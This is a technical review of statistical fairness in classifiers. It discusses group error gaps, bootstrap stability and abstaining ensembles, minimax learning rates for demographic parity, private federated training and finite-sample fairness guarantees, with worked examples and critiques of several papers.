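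Separate error curves for each group are more informative than a single curve for the gap. If group 1's error is 0.20 + 1/√n and group 0's is 0.10 + 3/√n, with n training cases from each group, the errors at 100 cases per group are 0.30 and 0.40. At 400 both are 0.25, and the model looks perfectly fair. At 10,000 they are 0.21 and 0.13, so both groups are better off, but there is a gap of 0.08 in the other direction. Chen and colleagues show that the difference between two such curves can change sign up to twice.

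They fitted curves to three datasets. On the Adult dataset of 32,561 people, they used random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict who earned more than $50,000. The forests missed about 45 percent of high-earning women and 39 percent of high-earning men. False positive rates were 3 percent for women and 11 percent for men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates by 40 percent.

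Extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gives gaps of about 0.04 for false negatives and 0.08 for false positives. The gaps with the existing data were 0.06 and 0.08, so more data of the same kind would remove about a third of the false-negative gap and none of the false-positive gap. The false-negative gap is uncertain, since the margin of error on the women's rate alone is 0.064. About 30 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women earned over $50,000, and a difference like that can leave a gap in false positives even for an optimal classifier.

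Chen and colleagues also tried to estimate noise directly. A method based on each person's nearest neighbors estimated the lowest achievable error at 0.10 to 0.19 for men and 0.04 to 0.07 for women, which suggests that noise accounts for much of the gap in total error. But another method gave an upper limit of 0.04 for men, below the first method's lower limit, so at least one of these limits is wrong. Such estimates need assumptions about the data that are hard to check.

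Looking for the group with the largest gap may be more practical. Among executives and managers, the forests missed 41 percent of high-earning women and 16 percent of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54 and 46 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that finer job categories for managers might help, because the existing features seem to explain managers' pay better for men than for women.

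The second dataset came from a Boston hospital. The team used the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care patients to predict who would die in the hospital, and compared the error across five ethnic groups. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though there were only 832 of them and 71 percent of all patients were White, so group size alone cannot explain the gaps. Some of the differences between groups shrank as the training set grew. Among cancer patients, however, error ranged from 12 percent for Hispanic patients to 30 percent for those recorded as "other", and judging by the learning curves, adding more patients would probably not help. For cancer patients, the team recommended collecting laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

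Book reviews gave the clearest case for collecting more data. The task was to predict a reader's rating from the text of 13,244 reviews, of which only 18 percent were of books by women. The squared error was 0.36 for women's books and 0.22 for men's. A follow-up test held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and increased the number for women's books from 10 to 100 percent of that number. The error for women's books ended up well below the error for men's. Extra reviews of women's books could therefore close the gap, but too many would reverse it, so the best way to divide a sampling budget depends on how each group's error changes as its data grows.

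The fitted floors for the reviews were 0.0013 and 0.0011, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that noise is equal. Those floors are hard to believe, because they imply that a model with enough data could predict a rating from the text to within about 0.03 stars, while two readers who write nearly the same review can easily differ by a whole star. In the team's own simulation, curves fitted to small samples estimated the floor poorly. The experiment that added reviews is better evidence than the extrapolation.

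More cases of the same kind closed the gap in one task, would probably close part of it in another, and looked unhelpful for an important subgroup in the third. These results support drawing learning curves before constraining a model, but they are weaker support for Chen and colleagues' conclusion that additional samples are often enough to improve fairness. Training a separate classifier for each group is no substitute for collecting more data. In preliminary tests, this gave higher error for both groups because each classifier had fewer cases to learn from.

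### Redrawing the sample

Cooper and colleagues point out that these experiments never measure variance directly. They measured it with the bootstrap, which imitates fresh samples when only one dataset exists. They set aside a test set, then built a new training set of the original size by picking people from the old one at random, with replacement. Some people appear several times in the new set, and about 37 percent don't appear at all.

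For each task and type of model, the team drew 101 such training sets, trained a model on each, and tested all 101 models on the same people. They repeated this with ten splits of the data into training and test sets, or five for the largest datasets. They trained several million models in total, including the ensembles described below. The smallest dataset was a German credit file that they cut to 690 people, and the largest held 576,978 Texas mortgage applications. The others were COMPAS, Adult, a Taiwanese credit file, New York mortgages, and California census data on income, employment and public health insurance.

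Their measure of stability is self-consistency, the probability that two of the retrained models agree about a given person. If B₀ models reject the person and B₁ accept, out of B in total, it equals

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

With 101 models, self-consistency is 1 when all of them agree and 0.495 when they split 50 to 51. A value of 0.75 or more requires at least 87 models to agree. Self-consistency measures stability without using the true label, so it can be 1 even when the models' shared decision is wrong.

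On COMPAS, random forests had a self-consistency below 0.7 for about half the people, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models predicted differently from the majority. For nearly a quarter, the models were almost evenly split, so whether such a person was classified as likely to reoffend depended almost entirely on which sample the developer happened to draw. This affected white and non-white defendants equally. On Adult, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but decisions about men were less stable than decisions about women.

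How often decisions flip depends heavily on the type of model. In the California income task, self-consistency fell below 0.75 for about half the people when the model was a single decision tree, about a third when it was a random forest, and only 1 percent when it was logistic regression. Logistic regression and random forests both had an average error of about 22 percent, so a developer could avoid nearly all the instability in that task by choosing logistic regression, the simpler model.

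### Voting, with the option to abstain

The usual remedy for unstable models is bagging, which trains many models on bootstrap samples and takes their majority vote. But when the vote is 51 to 50, two more models could reverse it. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the ensemble abstain when self-consistency is below a chosen level, 0.75 in their experiments. In a second version, each of the 101 votes comes from a bagged ensemble of 15 to 51 models. These votes agree more often, so the ensemble abstains less, but its error rate is higher on the people it classifies.

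The table gives results for random forests, in percent or percentage points. The last row for each dataset is converted from the published figures, for a reason explained below.

| | Single models, on average | Vote with abstention | Two-stage vote with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: undecided, non-white / white | – | 54 / 54 | 11 / 11 |
| COMPAS: gap in total error | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| COMPAS: demographic disparity | 13.0 | 24.3 | 18.6 |
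| COMPAS: false negative gap as published | 0.9 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| COMPAS: false negative gap, converted | 12 | 27 | 17 |
| Adult: undecided, men / women | – | 28 / 11 | 5 / 2 |
| Adult: gap in total error | 12.2 | 6.5 | 10.7 |
| Adult: demographic disparity | 20.0 | 17.1 | 19.0 |
| Adult: false negative gap as published | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Adult: false negative gap, converted | 10 | 17 | 10 |

Cooper and colleagues conclude that once researchers account for arbitrary decisions, all but two of the benchmarks are close to fair, and Adult is one of the exceptions. The gaps they found are much smaller than those in earlier work, notably ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS. They attribute the difference to researchers drawing conclusions from a handful of models.

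### How close to fair?

The conclusion depends on what the published rates measure. Cooper and colleagues define false positive and false negative rates in the usual way, as shares of the people with a given label. But the rates in their tables must be shares of the whole group, because the two add up to each group's total error. For logistic regression on COMPAS, for example, non-white defendants have 14.7 percent false positives, 18.3 percent false negatives and a total error of 33.0 percent.

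Dividing the published figures by the share of each group with the relevant label gives the usual false positive and false negative rates. Logistic regression missed about 37 percent of non-white defendants who reoffended and 53 percent of white defendants who reoffended, a gap of 16 points, compared with 2.4 in the table. The false positive gap is about 8 points instead of 2.1, with non-white defendants at the higher rate. On Adult, the converted false negative rates for random forests are roughly 46 percent for women and 37 percent for men, close to what Chen and colleagues found on the same data. The published figures, 5.3 percent for women and 11.6 percent for men, make men look worse off.

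The converted figures do not support the claim for COMPAS, where equalized odds is far from satisfied and both forms of voting widen the false negative gap. They support the claim better for other tasks, such as the Taiwanese credit data, where the converted gaps for logistic regression are about 1 point or less.

The gap in total error doesn't depend on this conversion, and it is indeed small on most of the benchmarks. But it was already small for the average single model, before any voting, so abstention did not create the near-equality. Averaging over 101 models removes the chance differences between them, and a single model can still have a sizable gap of its own. Cooper and colleagues found that individual models had radically different error rates by group. Their warning about papers that compare only a few models is therefore well founded. (The same spread gives a developer a choice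 of models, some with smaller gaps than others.)

On the German credit data, the smallest dataset, a finding of no significant difference is weak evidence of fairness. Women's total error under logistic regression varied by about 7 percentage points from one split of the data to another. With decision trees, the voting ensemble made no decision for 65 percent of people and approved at least 97 percent of the rest, and a classifier that approves nearly everyone treats both groups alike regardless of what it has learned.

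Abstaining also changes which people are compared. In the frontier example, suppose the classifier abstains for anyone with a score between 0.4 and 0.6, which is a quarter of each group. Error among the remaining people falls from 0.2875 to 0.233. But the acceptance rates become 67 and 33 percent, so demographic disparity grows from 0.25 to 0.33, because the borderline cases had been narrowing the gap between the groups. This probably also explains why disparity on COMPAS nearly doubled. Abstention doesn't have to increase disparity, since Schreuder and Chzhen's classifiers also leave some cases undecided but control the disparity among the rest.

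Somebody still has to decide the cases on which the vote abstains. On the Adult dataset, voting with abstention seems to cut error from 17 percent to 8. But it leaves out about 23 percent of people, and error among them was close to 40 percent. Including them, total error is about 15 percent, so most of the improvement came from leaving out hard cases. Cooper and colleagues accept that so many abstentions would be unacceptable in some applications, and that the threshold for abstaining should depend on the use. A court that used the random forests on COMPAS would have to decide more than half its cases some other way.

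They also report little evidence of a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Their experiments show that reducing variance can improve accuracy without a fairness constraint, which moves a classifier closer to the population frontier, but not that the frontier is flat. With a two-stage vote, demographic disparity on COMPAS was still 16 to 19 points, and the experiments did not measure how much accuracy a developer would lose by removing it.

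Cooper and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ko and colleagues in which fairness also improved when deep neural networks voted together. Cooper and colleagues disagree with Black, Leino and Fredrikson, whose 2022 method abstains only when it can't reliably tell which decision has the majority. Suppose 52 percent of 10,000 retrained models accept an applicant. Black and colleagues' rule would accept because the majority is statistically clear, while Cooper and colleagues' rule would abstain because a single model would have rejected the applicant 48 percent of the time. If the ensemble makes the decision, its answer is stable, so the objection is really that such a narrow vote gives too little reason to accept or reject the applicant.

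### Does a finite sample force unequal errors?

In the theoretical paper *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) argues that disparity between groups has three separate sources, which correspond closely to noise, bias and variance. The results for noise and bias are similar to Chen and colleagues'. For instance, if one group's error can't fall below 0.30, equal errors require an overall error of at least 0.30. Than also makes a new, stronger claim about limited data, that a finite sample makes disparity unavoidable even when a perfect classifier exists.

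Than measures disparity by a ratio of errors:

ratio = error outside group b / max(error in group b, c)

The floor c, a number above 0 and at most 1, keeps the ratio from becoming very large when group b's error is close to zero. The theorem is that for any training method and any sample size n, there is a population with no noise in which the expected ratio is at least 1/4.

The proof constructs such a population. Everyone in group b has a negative label. The other people belong to at least 2n equally common types, and each type has a label chosen at random. A sample of n people can include at most half the types. The labels of the rest are unrelated to the sample, so on average any method gets half of them wrong and has an error of at least 1/4 outside group b. The denominator can't exceed 1, so the ratio is also at least 1/4.

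But a ratio of 1/4 is not a minimum level of unfairness. The theorem doesn't rule out equal errors, which give a ratio of 1 as long as they aren't below the floor. For example, a classifier that tosses a coin for everyone has an error of 1/2 in both groups, so its ratio is 1 for any floor up to 1/2. With a floor of 1, the ratio is just the error outside group b and doesn't compare the groups. The proof shows that no method can guarantee a low error for a group with so many unrelated types. If the other group is easy to classify, the developer must either accept a gap or make unnecessary mistakes in that group.

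The proof does not depend on group size either. Than explains the result by the scarcity of data on small groups, but the proof would still hold if the hard group were 99 percent of the population. The theorem also uses a new population for each sample size. In any one of these populations, more data removes the gap, as the decomposition into bias, variance and noise would suggest. Suppose the hard group is half the population and has 2,000 types. A model memorizes the types it has seen, guesses the others and makes no mistakes in the easy group. The error gap then equals the hard group's error, which is shown in the second column below.

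| People in the sample | Error in the hard group | Ratio with c = 0.01 | Ratio with c = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.39 | 39 | 3,900 |
| 10,000 | 0.041 | 4.1 | 410 |
| 40,000 | 0.00002 | 0.002 | 0.2 |

The ratios in the last two columns are for the same classifiers and differ only in the floor. With 10,000 people, the hard group's error is 4 times the denominator under one floor and 410 times under the other. With 40,000, the gap is negligible and both ratios are below 1, even though the hard group still has all the errors.

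Than also claims a conflict between fairness and learning speed, but its argument doesn't establish one. It shows that the worst-case error is at least c(1 − p)/4, where p is group b's share of the population. If the floor shrinks slowly as the sample grows, so does this bound, and Than concludes that strict relative fairness can require exponentially many samples. However, the floor is part of the measurement and doesn't restrict the classifier. The proof already shows that the worst-case error is at least (1 − p)/4 at every sample size, whatever the floor, so a smaller c wouldn't let any method learn faster.

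There is still a case for using ratios. Than points out that errors of 0.51 and 0.50 differ by the same amount as errors of 0.02 and 0.01, but in the second pair one group's error rate is twice the other's. If each mistake is a missed diagnosis, that doubling matters. Than also cites the "four-fifths rule" in American employment guidelines, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of another's. That rule compares selection rates, which are usually well above zero, so it offers less support for ratios of very small errors.

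Small error rates also make a ratio hard to measure. If an auditor tests 100 people from each group and the true error rates are 0.02 and 0.01, the second group has no observed errors in 37 percent of audits. The ratio is then undefined unless the auditor sets a floor for the error rate, and the result depends on the floor chosen.

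## Demographic parity: the fastest possible learning rate

Than's theorem gives a minimum loss at each sample size, but the population changes with the sample size. A developer deciding whether to collect more data needs to know how quickly the unavoidable loss shrinks as the sample from one population grows. Zeng and colleagues find the best possible rate for demographic parity in their work on minimax rates, and give a method that achieves it. They assume two groups, a group-aware classifier, and a disparity tolerance α.

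### Fairness-aware excess risk

Without a fairness constraint, excess risk can't be negative, because no classifier has a lower error than the optimal one. With a constraint, excess risk is measured against the optimal fair classifier, and a classifier that breaks the constraint can have a lower error than that. In the earlier two-group example, a developer wanted a disparity of 0.10, for which the lowest error is 0.2920. An unlucky sample led to a disparity of 0.175 and an error of 0.2886, so the excess risk was −0.0034. Ignoring the constraint altogether would lower the excess risk further, to −0.0045.

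Zeng and colleagues therefore add a charge for the extra disparity. Let the optimal fair classifier have error E, disparity α and multiplier λ, and let the trained classifier have error E′ and disparity α′. When the constraint binds,

fairness-aware excess risk = (E′ − E) + λ(α′ − α).

These scores use the true multiplier, not the developer's estimate. The multiplier is 0.06 for a tolerance of 0.10, so the unlucky classifier scores −0.0034 + 0.06 × 0.075 = 0.0011, and the classifier that ignores the constraint scores 0.0045.

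Fairness-aware excess risk is the classifier's height above the tangent line to the population frontier at (α, E). At disparity α′, the line's height is E − λ(α′ − α). No classifier lies below this line, so the excess risk is never negative. It can be positive even for a classifier on the frontier, such as the unlucky one, because a convex curve rises above its tangent on both sides.

The same quantity can be calculated person by person. Each person on whom the trained and optimal classifiers disagree adds twice the distance between their score and their group's optimal threshold, so disagreements about people near the threshold add little. At parity in the example, λ is 0.1 and group 1's threshold is 0.60. Accepting someone in group 1 with a score of 0.58 reduces expected mistakes by 0.16 but adds a disparity penalty of 0.1/0.5 = 0.20. The net loss is 0.04, or 2 × 0.02.

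If the developer knows the scores in this example and estimates only λ, the sum over everyone comes to

1.25(estimated λ − 0.1)².

With 100 people per group, the estimated λ has a standard deviation of about 0.028, so the average is about 0.001. With 180 people from one group and 20 from the other, the average is nearly 0.003.

The square penalizes overshooting and undershooting equally. An estimate of 0.072 gives a disparity of 0.07 in favor of group 1 and an error 0.006 below that of the exact parity rule. An estimate of 0.128 gives a disparity of the same size in favor of group 0 and an error 0.008 above that of the exact parity rule. Both have a fairness-aware excess risk of 0.001, because the formula subtracts a disparity in favor of group 0. A low excess risk therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier meets the tolerance.

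### Three regimes

The importance of estimating λ depends on how the tolerance compares with the disparity of the best unconstrained classifier, which is 0.25 in the example.

- **The constraint binds.** With a tolerance of 0.10, the unconstrained classifier is too unequal. The thresholds have to move away from 1/2, by an amount that the developer must estimate.
- **Fair on the boundary.** With a tolerance of exactly 0.25, the unconstrained classifier just passes. The correct λ is zero, but about half of all samples will show a disparity above the tolerance and lead to an unnecessary correction.
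- **Automatically fair.** With a tolerance of 0.30, the unconstrained classifier passes with room to spare. With 100 people per group, the observed disparity would still exceed 0.30 in about 23 percent of samples. With 10,000 per group this would almost never happen, and the developer could leave both thresholds at 1/2.

When λ is zero, there is no charge for disparity, and fairness-aware excess risk is the same as ordinary excess risk.

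### The lower bound

A training method's worst case is the population in which its average fairness-aware excess risk is highest. The minimax rate is how fast this worst-case risk shrinks for the best method as the sample grows. The rate exists only if the populations are limited in some way. Zeng and colleagues assume that people with similar features have similar scores. This excludes populations like Than's, which no method can learn from the sample.

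The smoothness β describes how gradually scores change. If β is 1, the difference between two people's scores is at most a constant times the distance between their features. If β is 2, the slope also has to change gradually. The number of features is d.

The margin exponent γ describes how many people have scores near their group's optimal threshold. The share of people within a distance s of that threshold is at most a constant times s^γ. In the two-group example at parity, 25 percent of each group are within 0.10 of the threshold and 12.5 percent are within 0.05, so γ is 1. If γ were 4 and 25 percent were still within 0.10, 1.6 percent would be within 0.05.

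Zeng and colleagues prove that, for every method, the worst-case average is at least a constant times

n^(−(γ+1)β/(2β+d)) + n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ)),

where n is the sample size. The first term comes from estimating the scores and also applies to classification without a fairness constraint. The second comes from estimating the thresholds.

A simple method of estimating scores explains the first term. It estimates a person's score by averaging the labels of everyone whose features lie within a distance h of theirs. These neighbors' true scores differ from the person's by up to about h^β, and there are about nh^d neighbors, so the average has a sampling error of about 1/√(nh^d). A larger h increases the error from differing scores but reduces the sampling error. The best balance leaves an error e of about n^(−β/(2β+d)). This error changes the decision only for people whose scores are within e of the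 threshold, who make up a share of about e^γ. Each of them adds at most about 2e, so the total is proportional to e^(γ+1), which is the first term.

A sample of n people gives acceptance rates to within about 1/√n. If moving a threshold by s changes the acceptance rate by about s^γ, the sample is too small to distinguish thresholds closer together than n^(−1/(2γ)). The people between the true and estimated thresholds make up about 1/√n of the population, and each adds at most twice the distance between the two thresholds to the loss. Multiplying that share by that distance shows that the loss from misestimating the thresholds scales as n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ)). In the two-group example γ is 1, so the loss should shrink as 1/n. It does, averaging 0.2/n when the groups are sampled equally.

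### When the thresholds are the bottleneck

The slower term eventually dominates. The threshold term is slower only if γ exceeds 1 + d/(2β). With β = 1 and four features, this cut-off is 3, so the threshold term eventually dominates for γ = 4 but not for γ = 1.

| β = 1, d = 4 | γ = 1 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Term from the scores | n^(−1/3) | n^(−5/6) |
| Term from the thresholds | n^(−1) | n^(−5/8) |
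| Slower term | scores | thresholds |
| Data needed to halve the slower term | 8 times as much | 3 times as much |

The fairness constraint does not slow the rate for γ = 1. It does for γ = 4, since halving the score term alone would take only 2.3 times as much data. With γ = 4, so few people are near the threshold that it is harder to locate. Learning is still faster than for γ = 1, because small errors in the scores change few decisions when few people are near the threshold.

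A modified version of the two-group example shows this. In it, 25 percent of each group still lies within 0.10 of the parity thresholds, but these members become sparser toward the thresholds, so that γ is 4. The next table gives the loss when the scores are known and the disparity estimated from the sample is off by one standard deviation.

| People per group | Threshold error, γ = 1 | Loss, γ = 1 | Threshold error, γ = 4 | Loss, γ = 4 |
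|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.0010 | 0.073 | 0.0041 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.00001 | 0.041 | 0.0002 |

Using 100 times as much data reduces the loss by a factor of 100 when γ = 1 and 18 when γ = 4. The threshold term shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, however large γ is.

Values of γ above 1 are probably rare when the constraint binds. They require the density of scores to fall to zero exactly at the optimal thresholds in both groups, and those thresholds depend on the tolerance. In the altered example, this happens only at exact parity. At a tolerance of 0.01, the thresholds move to about 0.555 and 0.445, where the density is a third of what it was in the original example, and γ is 1 again. Whenever scores have a density, the tolerances for which the constraint binds and γ exceeds 1 form a set of total length zero. A low density of scores near the thresholds can still make λ hard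 to estimate from a few hundred people, as the first row of the table shows, but as the sample grows, estimating the scores will usually be what limits the learning rate.

With 20 features, β = 1 and γ = 1, the score term shrinks as n^(−1/11), so halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data. Developers avoid this slow rate by assuming more than smoothness. For instance, if a logistic regression model has the right form, the error in its scores shrinks as 1/√n, and for γ = 1 both sources of loss then shrink as 1/n.

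### A misprint in the margin condition

The threshold argument also needs a minimum number of people near the thresholds. If there were none, the acceptance rates would not change as the thresholds moved, and we couldn't tell from the sample where to put them. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a lower margin condition. As printed, it requires the share of people within s of the threshold to be at least a constant times s^(1/γ).

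For γ above 1, this conflicts with the upper limit of a constant times s^γ. If γ is 4 and s is 0.0001, the share would have to be at least a constant times 0.1 and at most a constant times 10⁻¹⁶. Whatever the constants, no population can satisfy both limits once s is small enough. Taken literally, the theorem would cover no populations in the only range where the thresholds are the bottleneck.

The proof verifies the lower condition with the exponent γ. It uses 1/γ only to convert a share of people back into a distance between scores, so the 1/γ in the printed condition is almost certainly a slip. Replacing it with γ removes the conflict and leaves the stated rate unchanged. As of June 2025, Zeng and colleagues had posted only the original version of March 2024, without a correction.

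### How the lower bound is proved

Both halves of the proof construct populations that a sample of n people cannot reliably tell apart, but which call for different decisions.

The construction for the score term divides the feature space into small cells and sets the score in each cell slightly above or slightly below the threshold. With a million people and four features, each divided into ten intervals, there are 10,000 cells of about 100 people. The share of positive labels in a cell has a standard deviation of about 0.05. If the true score is 0.05 above or below the threshold, even the best guess of which side it falls on will be wrong for about one cell in six. Smoothness limits how much scores can vary between neighboring cells, and the margin condition limits how many cells can be this close to the threshold. Under a fairness constraint, changing the scores can also move the optimal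 thresholds, so the construction has to prevent this, for example by raising the score in as many cells as it lowers.

For the threshold term, it is enough to consider two populations that have the same score function and differ only in how common each combination of features is. In the two-group example, the second population could have 5 percent of group 1 moved from scores below 0.5 to scores above 0.7, which changes the parity thresholds from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.62 and 0.38. In a sample of 100 people from group 1, the share above 0.6 has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so the developer cannot reliably tell which population the sample came from. If the developer chooses thresholds halfway between the two pairs, each threshold is off by 0.01 for either population, and the loss is about 0.0001. With four times as much data, the developer could detect a shift half as large, and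 the unavoidable loss would fall to a quarter of its size.

In this second problem, the developer doesn't know how people are distributed across scores. Learning the score function perfectly would not help, since the function is the same in both populations. Unlabeled data would be enough to learn the distribution, as in Schreuder and Chzhen's method.

### The FairBayes-DDP+ algorithm

Zeng and colleagues' method, FairBayes-DDP+, estimates each part of the optimal fair classifier and puts the estimates together:

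1. Estimate the score function in each group and the groups' shares of the population.
2. Put these estimates into the threshold formulas for demographic parity. Start with λ at zero and, if the disparity in the data is above the tolerance, change λ until it is not.
3. Apply the resulting threshold to each group, with a small offset.

An offset is useful when many people have a true score exactly at the threshold. Their estimated scores fall slightly above or below it, so a sharp cut-off would accept or reject them based on estimation noise. With a band around the threshold, the developer can treat them as tied and accept the right proportion by lottery.

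Zeng and colleagues prove that the method attains the lower bound, so no other method can have a faster worst-case rate under the same assumptions. The result requires a first step that learns the scores as fast as smoothness permits. The rate leaves out constant factors, so a lender can't use it to calculate the loss from a sample of 200 people.

On the Adult dataset, the results at two tolerances were as follows.

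| Tolerance | Disparity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.008 | 0.791 |
| 0.14 | 0.135 | 0.808 |

The near-parity classifier was 1.7 percentage points less accurate than the one with a disparity tolerance of 0.14. If both classifiers are on the frontier, λ averages about 0.13 between them. The near-parity classifier's remaining disparity of 0.008 is close to what chance alone would produce. Adult's standard test set has about 16,000 people, a third of them women. On a test set like this, a perfectly equal classifier that accepted about 20 percent of each group would show an average absolute disparity of about 0.005.

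Zeng and colleagues also report that the method was faster than several existing ones and had a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy. It is fast because a new tolerance requires only a new λ, whereas the reductions method has to retrain the classifier many times. But the Adult dataset is large enough for a developer to estimate two thresholds precisely, so these results are stronger evidence for the method than for the predicted rates on small samples.

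### When the features are curves

Some features are whole curves, such as a recording of brain activity over time. A curve has a value at every moment, so it counts as infinitely many features. As the number of features d grows, the exponent of the score term approaches zero, so smoothness alone is not enough for a useful learning rate.

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification*, extend the theory to this case. For curves, the score function is often impossible to write down, so they use a likelihood ratio instead, which measures how much more probable a curve is among people with a positive label than among people in the same group with a negative one. The optimal fair classifier accepts someone in group 1 if

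likelihood ratio > (negative share / positive share) × (p1 + λ)/(p1 − λ).

Both shares are of group 1's labels, and p1 is group 1's share of the population. For group 0, the signs of λ are reversed. This is the threshold rule for scores, rewritten in terms of odds. In the two-group example, the unconstrained cut-offs are 0.67 for group 1 and 1.5 for group 0, and at exact parity both are 1.

To estimate the ratio from data, Hu and colleagues assume that the curves are Gaussian processes, so their values at any set of times follow a joint normal distribution. Within a group, people with positive and negative labels may have different average curves, but their curves must vary around those averages in the same way. The method, Fair-FLDA, estimates the averages and breaks the variation into its main patterns. It then computes each person's likelihood ratio and sets a threshold for each group.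 It can also control the equal opportunity gap or the gap in false positive rates.

Hu and colleagues prove that Fair-FLDA meets the fairness constraint with high probability, and they bound its excess risk with a separate term for fairness. Both results rely heavily on the assumption of normality, which real recordings may not satisfy.

Curves can also be classified perfectly if the average curves for the two labels differ in a way too irregular to arise from ordinary variation. Hu and colleagues leave this case out of their theory because it is easier. Demographic parity could still reduce accuracy in this case, since it can rule out even a perfect classifier.

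### Private data on several servers

Several hospitals may want to train one classifier without sharing patient records. In *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, Xue and Yu (2026) require each server to add random noise to whatever it sends out. Under differential privacy, changing one person's record can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small extra allowance. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise.

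They divide the fairness-aware excess risk into four parts:

- the intrinsic cost of classification
- the extra cost of keeping classification private
- the cost of fairness without privacy
- the extra cost of keeping the fairness step private

The two parts that don't involve privacy correspond to Zeng and colleagues' terms for scores and thresholds.

In Xue and Yu's main algorithm, FDP-Fair, each server uses half its data to estimate the scores and group shares, and the other half to help find λ. Finding λ privately is difficult because it requires the disparity at many candidate values. If the servers released a separate figure for each of 1,024 candidates, every release would use up some of the permitted privacy loss, so each figure would need a lot of noise.

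The servers instead place people in intervals according to the value of λ at which their decision would change. They count the people in each half of the range, each quarter, and so on, and add noise to every count. With 1,024 of the smallest intervals there are ten rounds of halving, and each person appears in only one interval per round. The central server can then estimate how many people lie beyond any candidate value by adding at most ten noisy counts. The true disparity never rises as λ increases, but the noisy estimates may, so the algorithm fits a sequence to them that never rises. For data on a single server, Xue and Yu give a simpler algorithm that doesn't need the intervals.

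Xue and Yu prove that both algorithms meet the fairness constraint with high probability. The noise they specify for the estimated group shares gives a rough idea of what is lost by protecting privacy. The table assumes one server, two equally large groups, ε = 1 and an extra allowance of 1 in 100,000.

| Training records | Standard deviation from sampling | Standard deviation from privacy noise |
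|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

Privacy noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n and sampling error in proportion to 1/√n, so privacy noise is the larger of the two in small samples and matters little in large ones. Dividing the data among servers increases the privacy noise. If ten hospitals have 1,000 training records each and their estimates get equal weight, the privacy noise in the combined group share has a standard deviation of 0.0065, about three times as much as if one hospital had all 10,000 records. The scores need more noise than the group shares because each score estimate depends on the few people with similar features, and one person's record makes a larger difference among 100 neighbors than among 10,000 patients.

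## Equal opportunity with a guarantee: the cost of a safety margin

A developer who tunes the thresholds until the observed disparity equals the tolerance gets roughly the right disparity on average. But most developers train a classifier only once, and in any one sample the true disparity is about as likely to be above the tolerance as below it. FairBayes-DDP+ is guaranteed to meet the tolerance only as the sample size approaches infinity. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) sets the stricter requirement that the disparity be at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, at the developer's own sample size and without assumptions about the population's distribution.

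Hou and Zhang meet this requirement with a safety margin, which tightens the constraint on the sample, whereas the slack in the reductions method loosens it. They mostly study the equal opportunity gap, but the effect is easiest to see with demographic parity in the two-group example.

### How much error a margin adds

With a tolerance of 0.15, the optimal fair classifier in that example has an error of 0.2895. Suppose the developer knows the scores and sets the thresholds with 100 people from each group. The true disparity then varies around its target with a standard deviation of about 0.07. In 5 percent of samples, it exceeds the target by more than 0.116 (1.645 standard deviations). To stay below 0.15 with 95 percent confidence, the developer has to aim for a disparity of 0.034.

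| People per group | Margin | Target disparity | Error at the target | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.116 | 0.034 | 0.2968 | 0.0073 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.113 | 0.2912 | 0.0017 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.138 | 0.2900 | 0.0005 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.146 | 0.2896 | 0.0001 |

These margins guard only against disparities in favor of group 1. A disparity of more than 0.15 in favor of group 0 occurs in about 0.5% of samples in the first row and almost never in the other rows.

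Greater confidence requires a larger margin. With 100 people per group, 99 percent confidence would require a margin of 0.164, which is more than the whole tolerance. Even at 95 percent confidence, 100 people per group are too few to guarantee a tolerance below about 0.14, because a rule with equal observed rates has a true disparity of more than 0.14 in either direction in 5 percent of samples. The exception is a rule that accepts or rejects nearly everyone, because its true disparity is close to zero.

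### The algorithm

Hou and Zhang assign each person a number φ, the amount by which accepting that person changes the disparity. For the equal opportunity gap, φ is η/q1 in group 1 and −η/q0 in group 0, where q1 and q0 are again the shares of the population who belong to each group and have a positive label. The optimal fair classifier accepts a person if

2η − 1 > λφ,

which gives the equal opportunity thresholds derived earlier. The algorithm estimates each part of this rule:

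1. On training data, estimate η and φ with any model.
2. On separate calibration data, apply a threshold of 1/2 to the estimated scores and see which group the observed gap favors.
3. Raise λ from zero to reduce that gap, and stop at the smallest value for which the observed gap is at most α minus the margin.
4. Classify new people with the rule above, using the estimates of η and φ and this λ.

The margin relies on uniform convergence because the developer chooses λ after looking at the calibration data. Only λ varies, so the VC dimension is at most 2, whether the scores come from a logistic regression or a large neural network. The margin depends on δ and on the number of people with a positive label in each group's calibration data. As with Schreuder and Chzhen's method, poor scores harm only accuracy.

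The theorem requires a tolerance of at least twice the margin. For group-blind classifiers, it also adds an allowance for people whose φ the model estimates with the wrong sign. With more than two groups, or with equalized odds, λ becomes a list of numbers and the search gets harder. Hou and Zhang still guarantee fairness, but they compare their classifier's error with that of the optimal classifier at a somewhat stricter tolerance.

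### The excess-risk bound

Let ε be the margin, e the largest error in the estimated scores, f the largest error in the estimates of φ, and γ the margin exponent. Hou and Zhang prove that, with high probability, the classifier's excess risk is at most a constant times

λε + e^(γ+1) + (λf)^(γ+1).

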